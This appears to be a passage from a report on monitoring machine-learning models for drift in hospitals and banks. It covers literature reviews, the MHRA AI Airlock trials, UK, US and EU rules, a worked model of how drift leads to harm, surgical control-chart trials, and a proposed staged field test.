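Hospitals and banks publish few accounts of their own monitoring, but engineers and vendors describe monitoring in blogs, white papers and product documentation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 such sources and 37 academic ones. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

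The review found that software can usually handle the early steps of the monitoring loop, which are collecting the data, detecting a problem and notifying someone. People still do much of the work of setting up the monitor, finding the cause and responding. Most monitoring covers the step that turns prepared inputs into predictions, and none of the 94 sources covered a whole system, from the data feed to the decisions staff make. In the earlier creatinine example, a monitor on the prediction step might show that risk scores had jumped but not that the laboratory had changed its units.

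An earlier review by some of the same researchers, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), was gloomier. It found that automated tools were scarce and that the literature often overlooked the challenges practitioners face. The reviews may differ because they used different sources. Of the 136 works in the 2025 review, 100 were academic, whereas the 2026 review relied mostly on practitioners and vendors, and vendors have products to promote. The 2025 review also found that tools for tracking performance and drift were more mature than tools for tracking concerns such as fairness.

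*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and accountability into practice. The review found many tools that detect or document problems in one part of a system, but few that connect an alarm to a person accountable for it. Selecting the studies involved a lot of judgement. Two reviewers choosing which full papers to include had an agreement score of only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

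### Too many alerts

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* reports interviews with 18 engineers, some of whom described alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because there are too many. One engineer estimated that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, though some of those may have been correct but not urgent. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common alert fatigue is.

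At the invented hospital, uncorrected daily tests of 14 inputs would raise false alarms on about 15 days a month. If each day's alarms took two hours to investigate, someone would spend about 30 hours a month on them. A better detector would reduce this work, but Naveed and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that monitoring also depends on clear responsibilities, procedures for passing problems on, and the organisation's ability to act.

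### The FAMOS dashboard in Leeds and Glasgow

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has tested one monitoring system with its maker. It did so in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out products and examine how the rules apply to them. The company Newton's Tree brought FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks three measures:

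| Measure | What it tracks | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Data input quality | How new inputs differ from earlier ones | New equipment, different patients or poor images |
| AI inference values | The model's outputs over time | A change in the model, its surroundings or the patients |
| AI/human agreement | How often staff agree with the model | Staff trusting the model too much, or the model becoming more or less accurate |

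None of the three requires a confirmed diagnosis, so the dashboard can update quickly. But radiologists' agreement with a model doesn't measure its accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of X-rays and radiologists catch 90% of its mistakes. They then disagree with it on 9% of X-rays. If the model's error rate doubles to 20% while radiologists catch only 45% of its mistakes, because they are tired or have come to trust it more, they still disagree on 9% and the dashboard would show no change.

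The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a trial at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, using chest X-ray models from Qure.ai and Annalise. Results appeared on the trial's dashboard with little delay. X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many image artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. The Glasgow X-rays also formed four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A monitor with a single reference window for all four hospitals could flag a change in the share of X-rays from each hospital as a change in patients.

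Staff readers in Glasgow increasingly agreed with the models over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The report's summary calls the Glasgow trend a pattern of over-reliance and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. But the claim in the detailed results, which come from an interim analysis, is only that the trend may suggest a susceptibility to over-reliance.

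The caution is justified. Three of the four readers in Leeds were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and they worked standard hours. All four in Glasgow were trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of experience, working hours and site. The MHRA also acknowledges that a single reader could have driven the trend. The summary mentions only 180 reviewed reports. If the eight readers shared them equally, each read about 22, too few to estimate one reader's agreement rate much more precisely than ±17 percentage points.

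The trial was retrospective, and the models' outputs did not affect patient care. The trial supports the claim that a dashboard can display trends across hospitals. The published results don't include a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a confirmed case of model drift, so they can't show how many drifts FAMOS would catch or how much harm it would prevent.

### Workshops called simulations

The AI Airlock also held "simulation workshops", in which clinicians, regulators, engineers, lawyers and company staff heard introductory presentations and then discussed a regulatory problem. The workshops involved no computer tests, generated no data and injected no drift. MHRA staff took notes, and the agency describes the pilot workshops' findings as exploratory because it had no structured method for analysing them.

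MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in the workshop on monitoring, held on 4 March 2025, said manufacturers' monitoring tended to be limited and to start only after an incident. The more active manufacturers tracked how often their software ran successfully, sometimes for separate groups of patients, or looked for trends in the data.

The MHRA had received few incident reports about AI devices. Participants suggested that the devices might be working well, that people might not know what to report or how, that effective monitoring might be too difficult, or that manufacturers might fear a report would look like an admission of fault. We can't tell from the number of reports which explanation is right.

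Gradual drift is especially easy to miss in this way. The heart-failure programme adds 12 errors a month to the readmission model's usual 20. If ten nurses followed up the discharged patients, each would see about one more wrong prediction a month. None would have much reason to report it, although the model's error rate had risen by 60%.

### Where to set the threshold

Participants suggested that a deviation of 5%, for example, could trigger an investigation by the manufacturer. Anyone applying such a rule would need to know whether the 5% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. Suppose the readmission model normally flags 20% of the hospital's 200 monthly discharges, or 40 patients. A relative change of 5% is two flags, and chance alone would cause a change at least that large in about four months out of five. A change of five percentage points is ten flags, and chance would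 cause a change at least that large in about one month in eleven.

They also proposed two thresholds, a lower one for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. The higher threshold must still leave time to prevent harm. Some participants warned against setting thresholds so low that manufacturers update models constantly, because frequent updates may themselves make performance drift.

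Another proposal was for each hospital to set its own thresholds. This fits ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which advises against universal limits on acceptable risk. Local thresholds can reflect a hospital's patients and staffing, but they make it harder for a manufacturer to compare alarms across hospitals.

### Who has to act

A threshold breach doesn't establish that the model made an error, so someone has to investigate with more data. Manufacturers are ultimately responsible for monitoring their devices, but hospitals hold most of the information about patients and working conditions. Each side complained that the other did not engage enough. The MHRA warns that a problem could go unaddressed even after a dashboard has flagged it, because nobody knows who is accountable for responding.

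Missing data can also limit what an investigation finds. Hospitals often have incomplete demographic records, and FAMOS did not include them, so participants worried that it could miss a decline in a model's performance for one group of patients.

Participants disagreed about which problems should go to the regulator. The hospital's own managers might be better placed to handle some breaches, such as a change in how staff use a model. But UK rules treat erroneous results from diagnostic devices as reportable incidents. If the readmission model counted as such a device and every wrong prediction as an erroneous result, its manufacturer would have to report 240 incidents a year from this one hospital even when the model worked as expected. Some participants feared that so many reports would overwhelm the system. The MHRA says manufacturers must legally report incidents however many there are,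 but it offers tailored arrangements to those with many reports.

### Thresholds that matter to patients

The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that a monitoring threshold should reflect clinical importance as well as statistical significance. Three of the products illustrate why this is difficult:

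- **Octopath**, which looks for cancer in tissue images, caught about 91% of cases but varied noticeably from week to week, which the report attributes to changes in the patients.
- **Eye2Gene** helps to identify rare inherited eye diseases. Each hospital sees few patients, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis, so reliable labels are scarce.
- **DeepX AI** assesses possible skin cancers. UK data contain few images of darker skin, so good overall performance could hide poor results for some patients.

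Phase 2 also directly compared controlled and live tests of TORTUS, a program that writes clinical notes. TORTUS had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it into exceeding its intended role. The safeguard greatly reduced such lapses in virtual tests but had no significant effect in live use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the program. TORTUS generates text, unlike the predictive models discussed so far, but a drift detector can have the same problem if engineers test it only against changes that rarely happen.

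### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that detects drift may need permission to correct it. A predetermined change control plan sets out which changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what results are acceptable. Once the manufacturer has approval for the plan, it can make those changes without a full new assessment each time.

The MHRA held another workshop on these plans on 11 February 2026. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants supported linking the plan to monitoring data, so that a planned update could go ahead only while performance stayed within stated limits. They also thought the plan should exclude any change whose effects nobody can monitor adequately. But there is no official minimum for adequate monitoring.

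Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows any update that raises the error rate by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. Four updates that each add 0.8 points would all pass, but together they would add 3.2 points, more than the hospital's three-point tolerance for harmful drift. Comparing every version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the total increase.

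Participants also wanted plans to state when a manufacturer must return to an earlier version. Going back to working without AI may be unrealistic if the hospital has since changed its staffing and procedures.

### Medical device rules in the UK and the US

In Great Britain, rules that took effect in 2025 require medical device manufacturers to plan their monitoring, track performance throughout a device's life and report incidents. The MHRA expects manufacturers to consider the risks relevant to a device's purpose, but neither it nor the rules specify how to monitor drift. The law is also not yet well suited to gradual change. The MHRA notes that current requirements are based on the assumption that changes are distinct and detectable, with action typically following an identifiable incident.

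The UK government published draft regulations in 2026 that would give change control plans a legal basis. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, the plans would cover changes a manufacturer anticipates making to medical software. The MHRA says the provisions apply only to products that need assessment by an independent approved body, which excludes the lowest-risk class of device.

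Further changes are likely. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that an open call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't represent all clinicians or manufacturers. The commission that issued the call later recommended continuous real-world monitoring and a staged approval process, which *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance alone doesn't change a manufacturer's legal duties.

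In the US, device manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused, and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days. A drift alarm that comes before any harm will often fall outside this rule. US law has allowed change control plans since the end of 2022. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and what should trigger a response, which suggests it had not settled on a standard method.

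### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. They must have a written monitoring plan proportionate to the risk. High-risk systems include many medical devices that need independent assessment and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also monitor them and inform the provider of risks.

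As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A bank or manufacturer should check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply to it.

### Guidance on bank models

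In 2011, well before the AI Act, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7) telling banks to monitor models continually and compare predictions with outcomes. They also told banks to track how often staff override a model, because frequent overrides can mean the model needs revision. Banks can count overrides long before a loan defaults, but this measure has the same weakness as AI/human agreement in FAMOS, since staff may be wrong or may stop questioning the model.

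Under EU law, banks that calculate capital with their own credit models must compare predicted and actual default rates for each grade of borrower, and investigate if the actual rate is outside the expected range. The European Central Bank's 2019 reporting instructions specify the Jeffreys test for this comparison. Suppose a bank predicts that 2% of the 1,000 borrowers in a grade will default within a year, and 28 do. The test represents the true default rate by a beta distribution with parameters 28 + ½ and 972 + ½. This gives about a 4% chance that the true rate is 2% or lower, so the model probably understates the risk.

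The calculation takes seconds, but the bank must wait a year for the outcomes. It may then need weeks to validate and deploy a replacement, as the bank in Luxembourg did.

### No required detection rate

None of these rules or guidance documents sets a minimum recall, a maximum detection delay or a maximum false alarm rate for drift monitors. A manufacturer could therefore comply by assigning the required tasks and following a documented monitoring plan, yet still miss most harmful drifts.

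The rules also give little guidance on simulated evidence. According to the MHRA, UK device regulations and the associated guidance don't specify whether or how manufacturers can use synthetic data to demonstrate compliance. The FDA's 2023 guidance on assessing the credibility of computer simulations covers models of physical processes, such as the stress on an implant, and excludes standalone machine-learning models. Bank supervisors ask for stress tests under hypothetical economic conditions. These tests show how a bank or its models would respond to a recession, but they don't measure how reliably a monitor would detect one.

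Manufacturers can still use simulated faults in their own tests. For example, a manufacturer can send records with the wrong creatinine units through a copy of a hospital's system to check that the alarm reaches the right person and that the planned repair works. A regulator could inspect the results, but would need evidence from live use to judge how often such faults occur and whether staff respond in time.

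## Why simulated results can overstate safety gains

A detection rate measures only the first step in preventing harm from drift. After an alarm, someone has to investigate, find the right cause and choose a remedy that works. The hospital or bank using the model then has to approve the remedy and deploy it. Until it does, the model keeps making the extra errors caused by the drift.

### The chain from drift to harm avoided

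Suppose a drift adds e errors a week and would last T weeks if nobody acted. The average number of errors that a monitor avoids is

d × i × f × e × (T − w − a)

Here *d* is the chance that the monitor detects the drift, *i* is the chance that someone investigates the alarm, and *f* is the chance that the investigation leads to a correct diagnosis and an effective fix. Detection takes *w* weeks, and approving and deploying the fix takes another *a* weeks. If *w* + *a* is longer than *T*, the monitor prevents nothing.

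In the invented example below, a drift adds 10 errors a week for a year, or 520 in total. The last column starts from the values in use and changes one link at a time to its simulated value.

| Link | In simulation | In use | Errors avoided in use if only this link matched the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts detected | 90% | 60% | 181 |
| Alarms investigated | 100% | 70% | 173 |
| Time to detection | 1 week | 12 weeks | 158 |
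| Fixes that work | 100% | 80% | 151 |
| Approval and deployment | Instant | 4 weeks | 134 |

The simulated monitor avoids 0.9 × 10 × 51 = 459 errors, or 88% of the total. The monitor in use avoids 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 × 36 ≈ 121, or 23%, which is 338 fewer. Raising its detection rate to 90% would avoid only 60 more errors. Getting staff to investigate every alarm would avoid 52 more, and might cost less than developing a better detector.

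The ranking depends on how long the drift lasts. If the drift ended by itself after 26 weeks, the current monitor would avoid only 34 errors. Detecting the drift after one week would raise that number to 71, while a 90% detection rate would raise it only to 50. If the drift ended within 16 weeks, any fix would come too late.

Monitoring can also cause errors. Suppose one false alarm a year leads to a needless update that adds two errors a week for ten weeks. If harmful drift occurs once every four years, monitoring prevents 121 errors in that time but causes 80, for a net gain of about ten a year. A simulation that includes drift in every run and leaves out the errors caused by false alarms would overstate this gain.

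Avoiding an error also doesn't always prevent harm. The heart-failure programme's 12 extra errors a month are false alarms about patients who would have stayed well anyway. Correcting them would save the nurses 12 phone calls but wouldn't prevent any readmissions. Anyone claiming a safety gain therefore has to specify which errors the monitor avoids and what they would have led to.

### Two trials of monitoring in surgery

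The review by El Arab and colleagues found no trials of whether monitoring clinical AI improves outcomes. But researchers have run large trials of control charts for surgical results, where an alarm also has to lead to an investigation and a change in care before it can improve outcomes.

Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomised 40 French surgical departments. Half received quarterly charts of deaths, intensive care stays, reoperations and severe complications. Their rate of major adverse events fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event avoided for every 114 patients.

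Besides receiving charts, each department had two staff who trained for three days, led review meetings and kept a log of changes in care, which recorded 20 changes on average. The nine departments that followed the programme most closely improved most, but they chose how closely to follow it, so they may have differed in other ways. The trial measured the effect of the whole programme, so it can't isolate the effect of the alarms.

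A trial in 29 US hospitals had a different result. In *Large-scale empirical optimisation of statistical control charts*, Ilieş, Anderson and colleagues looked for the chart settings that best detect rises in surgical infections. Several of them also ran the trial, which added weekly optimised charts to the hospitals' usual surveillance. According to *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections*, the charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods. Those 74 investigations also found 458 infections with several lapses in good practice, compared with 120 from the usual methods.

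Yet infections didn't fall. The rate was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them. The adjusted ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), which makes a reduction of more than about 6% unlikely. The two trials differ in too many ways to show that the response programme explains the French trial's success. But the US trial shows that better detection and three times as many investigations can leave the rate of harm unchanged.

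### Where simulations overstate the gain

Simulations can be too optimistic at every link in the chain:

| Link | Choice made in the simulation | Why the gain may be smaller in use |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Researchers choose a drift that is easy to detect | Real drift may be smaller or leave the inputs unchanged |
| Detection | They tune thresholds on the test data | The threshold may suit new data less well |
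| Time to detection | Labels arrive immediately | Errors continue while the hospital waits for outcomes |
| Investigation | Drift is frequent, so most alarms are correct | Staff may stop checking if most alarms are false |
| Diagnosis | Researchers know which fault they injected | Staff may confuse a broken feed with a change in patients |
| Fix and approval | A working replacement takes over at once | Training, validation and approval take time, and the fix may fail |
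| Harm from monitoring | No simulated person reacts to alarms | Staff may make needless changes or lose trust in the model |

Several of these choices appear in earlier experiments. For example, Singh raised ages by 20 years, and Pullu and colleagues set their threshold partly using their test data. In the bank replay, realistic delays removed 29% of the gain from retraining.

An unrealistic choice at one link can also distort the next. In the earlier precision example, making drift rarer reduced the share of correct alarms from 95% to 27%. If staff responded by investigating 35% of alarms instead of 70%, the monitor in the worked example would avoid only 60 errors, even with the same detection rate.

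### Published claims tested against the chain

Rafael-Palou and colleagues conclude that monitoring each hospital separately can make a breast cancer prediction system more reliable, but their simulation tested only how well the monitoring detects drift. The adaptive version they recommend for hospitals without reference data of their own detected 82% of the batches with injected drift but also raised alarms on 21% of those without. The simulation ended at the alarm, so nobody investigated a cause or repaired a model. The study also did not measure whether the injected drift made the predictions less accurate.

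Narla argues that a single fairness audit at launch is unreliable and that organisations, including lenders, need continuous monitoring. But nine of the 14 alarms in the simulation came from models that had never met the fairness limit, so an audit of the adjusted model at launch would have caught them. The other five came from models trained on law-school data, so no model trained on lending data passed at launch and later set off an alarm.

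An alarm also wouldn't establish a breach of the law. Narla calls the limit of 0.1 a research convention and notes that US law on lending discrimination doesn't adopt the "four-fifths" rule that researchers often use. Narla also describes the monitor as a proof of concept and reports observing no drift in production.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) simulates a filter for alarms about patients rather than drift. The filter is for the NHS's remote monitoring of patients at home, where the paper reports that 74–99% of alerts are false. It silenced 82 of 98 simulated alarms (84%), but all 98 were false, so a filter that silenced everything would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether the filter would also silence real emergencies, which matters most for safety.

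Misro and colleagues present the result as evidence of feasibility, not clinical performance, and plan a test on 200 NHS cases. If half of those cases were real emergencies and the filter silenced none of them, the true share of emergencies it silences could still be as high as 3%.

A real case of drift can test more than a simulation does, including whether investigators can trace an alert to its cause. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can follow them up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that laboratories switched to a new test kit for one blood enzyme in March 2023. The monitoring system flagged the change in mid-2023, and investigators correctly traced it to the kit.

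The researchers then ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the change would have moved nearly 10% of patients' risk scores by more than 0.1 percentage points and about 1% by more than one percentage point. They present the case as evidence that monitoring can catch changes that would otherwise degrade a model, but they don't report whether the predictions became less accurate or whether any patient would have received different care. Detection and diagnosis worked, but such small changes probably did little harm.

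### Choosing between retraining, an alert and a rollback

The right response to drift depends on the cause. Going back to an earlier model is quick but helps only if a recent update caused the problem. If patients or treatments have changed, the earlier model may be even more out of date. Retraining can address such changes but needs outcome data from after the drift. An alert leaves the model unchanged while someone looks for the cause, which is safer if a data feed may have failed.

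*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* compared seven policies on eight real data streams and five with injected changes. Its own policy combines all three responses:

1. It retrains after a drift alarm if enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.
2. If it suspects drift but either condition fails, it sends an alert.
3. A new model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old model stays on standby.
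4. The policy returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupt.

The researchers scored each policy by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. They expected the combined policy to do at least as well as the others everywhere, but it didn't. When retraining cost the same as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or after each drift alarm. Only four streams had a range of retraining costs in which the combined policy clearly beat both of these and doing nothing. On one of them, retraining had to cost as much as 237 to 961 wrong predictions. The paper leaves open whether real costs fall within such ranges.

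The policy's caution also takes time, because it has to collect labels for training and then again at both trial stages. With the paper's settings and a 30-day wait for labels, a full cycle would require about 4,600 patients, or 23 months of discharges at the invented hospital. Removing the trial stages, and with them the possibility of a rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

The policy did reduce needless retraining. On the five streams with injected changes, it retrained before the change one-eighth to one-third as often as a policy that retrained after every drift alarm. This reduction would matter more at a hospital where each new model needs weeks of validation.

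One stream tested the kind of fault that rollback should handle best. Some inputs changed units and others went missing, in a pattern designed to escape the policy's data checks. The combined policy rolled back a poor new model after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs, but still made far fewer correct predictions than simple retraining. The researchers attribute the policy's poor results on this kind of data partly to smaller training sets. The fault also lasted until the end of the stream, so models trained on faulty data never had to handle corrected data. If a hospital retrained a model on wrong creatinine units and the laboratory then fixed them, the retrained model would start making errors.

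### Where simulations understate the gain

In the same experiment, a policy that only sent alerts scored slightly below doing nothing, because each alert lowered the score and no simulated person responded. Leaving out human reactions can therefore hide benefits as well as harms. The French departments may have gained from regular meetings about their results even when no chart raised an alarm, and a simulation of the alarms would not count that gain.

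An average detection rate can also hide how much more easily monitors detect large drifts than small ones. Suppose half of all drifts add 18 errors a week and half add two, and the monitor finds all of the large ones but only 20% of the small ones. The averages are still 10 errors a week and 60% detection. But if the other links are the same as in the worked example, the monitor avoids 185 errors per drift rather than the 121 calculated from the averages.

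A test that leaves out rare but severe faults has a similar effect. Suppose a broken feed adds 200 errors a week and staff would take ten weeks to notice it without a monitor. A monitor that led staff to fix it after two weeks would prevent 1,600 errors, as many as it would prevent in 13 drifts like the one in the worked example.

Staff who notice faults by themselves can cause a simulation to overstate or understate safety gains. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, hospital software teams said they often depended on clinicians to report faults. *Integrating the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model With Best Practices* describes a prescribing tool whose two-week pilot missed an error that a clinician reported after a month of use.

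If staff would have fixed the drift in the worked example after 26 weeks anyway, the monitor would prevent 34 errors rather than 121. A simulation that assumes nobody else would notice the drift therefore overstates the monitor's benefit. But a monitor's records can also help staff confirm and date a problem that never triggered an alarm, and a simulation that counts only alarms leaves out this benefit.

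Monitoring probably adds most when a tool fails to raise an alert, because staff are least likely to notice that kind of failure. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that such defects can go undetected for long periods. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* adds that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline.

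### The case for simulation as early evidence

Simulation lets researchers test dangerous faults without exposing patients to them. It can also reveal where a design fails. The filter tested by Misro and colleagues silenced every false alarm that fell within just one of five specialist areas, but only 70% of those that required it to resolve a conflict between its parts. The developers can work on that weakness before a live test.

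Early simulation can also save the cost of a field trial. The combined policy in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* seemed sensible but failed to beat simpler policies, and finding this out took computing time without putting patients at risk. A monitor that misses most harmful drifts under favourable conditions probably isn't worth a field trial, but if it succeeds, the remaining links are worth testing.

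### A staged field test

A group of hospitals could measure the gain in three stages.

In a silent monitoring study, every hospital runs the same monitor for a year, but nobody receives its alarms. Reviewers who don't know when the alarms occurred check outcomes in randomly chosen periods. This measures how often harmful drift occurs, how many drifts the monitor finds and how many false alarms it raises. The hospitals need a record of each prediction, and *A global log for medical AI* proposes a standard format that includes the model version, inputs, outputs, eventual outcome and user feedback.

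In a drill, the test team injects faults into a copy of the data feed and sends the resulting alarms to the staff who would normally respond. The live model is unaffected. The team measures how many alarms staff investigate, how often they find the right cause, and how long approval takes. If staff investigate 35 of 50 alarms, the estimated investigation rate is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points.

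In a randomised trial, half of the hospitals receive the alarms. The others keep their usual incident reporting while the same monitor runs silently. An independent committee sees every alarm and can warn a hospital about serious danger. These warnings would reduce the measured benefit, but withholding them would be hard to justify.

The main outcome should be harm to patients, such as readmissions that a correct prediction could have prevented. The model's error count is unsuitable because when a phone call prevents a predicted readmission, the correct prediction counts as an error. People outside the monitoring team should collect the outcomes. *A global log for medical AI* warns that a developer could reduce recorded harm by logging fewer events.

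Data from before the trial would greatly reduce the number of hospitals needed. Duclos and colleagues calculated that 20 hospitals per group, with 1,978 patients each before and during the programme, could detect a fall in adverse events from 10.9% to about 10%. Comparing each hospital with its own past cancels out lasting differences between hospitals. Without the earlier data, the differences between hospitals that they assumed would raise the requirement to roughly 1,000 hospitals per group.

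However, earlier data can't make drift more common. Suppose a quarter of hospitals each year have drift like that in the worked example. The monitor would then prevent an average of 30 errors per hospital per year, but the number of extra errors would range from zero at most hospitals to 520 at a few. A year-long trial would need about 750 hospitals per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if nothing else varied. It would need even more hospitals if only some errors caused harm.

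A smaller trial could compare the share of harmful drifts that hospitals fix within a year with and without alarms. If staff fix 10% without alarms and 40% with them, the trial would need about 32 drifts per group, or 43 hospitals per group for three years. Reviewers would have to look for drifts equally hard in both groups, because hospitals that receive alarms will find more. The trial would show whether monitoring leads to repairs, but researchers would still have to estimate how much harm the repairs prevented.

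Other trial designs are less suited to testing drift monitoring. In the US infection trial, all groups spent the first year without the new charts and then adopted them in turn, as Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues explain in the protocol. If hospitals adopted monitoring this way, a drift that affected all of them late in the trial, when most were using it, could make monitoring look harmful. In a crossover trial, hospitals would switch monitoring on and off, but a model repaired while monitoring was on would stay repaired after it was switched off.

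Hospitals in the comparison group may also start monitoring on their own. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) tested a programme to encourage English hospitals to use control charts and found that chart use rose in both groups. The trial should therefore record what monitoring each hospital does.

The drills can show whether the trial is worth running yet. If staff investigated only 20% of alarms, the monitor would lead to repairs for about 10% of drifts, and the smaller trial would need roughly 260 drifts per group instead of 32. In that case, the hospitals would do better to improve their response to alarms before running the trial.
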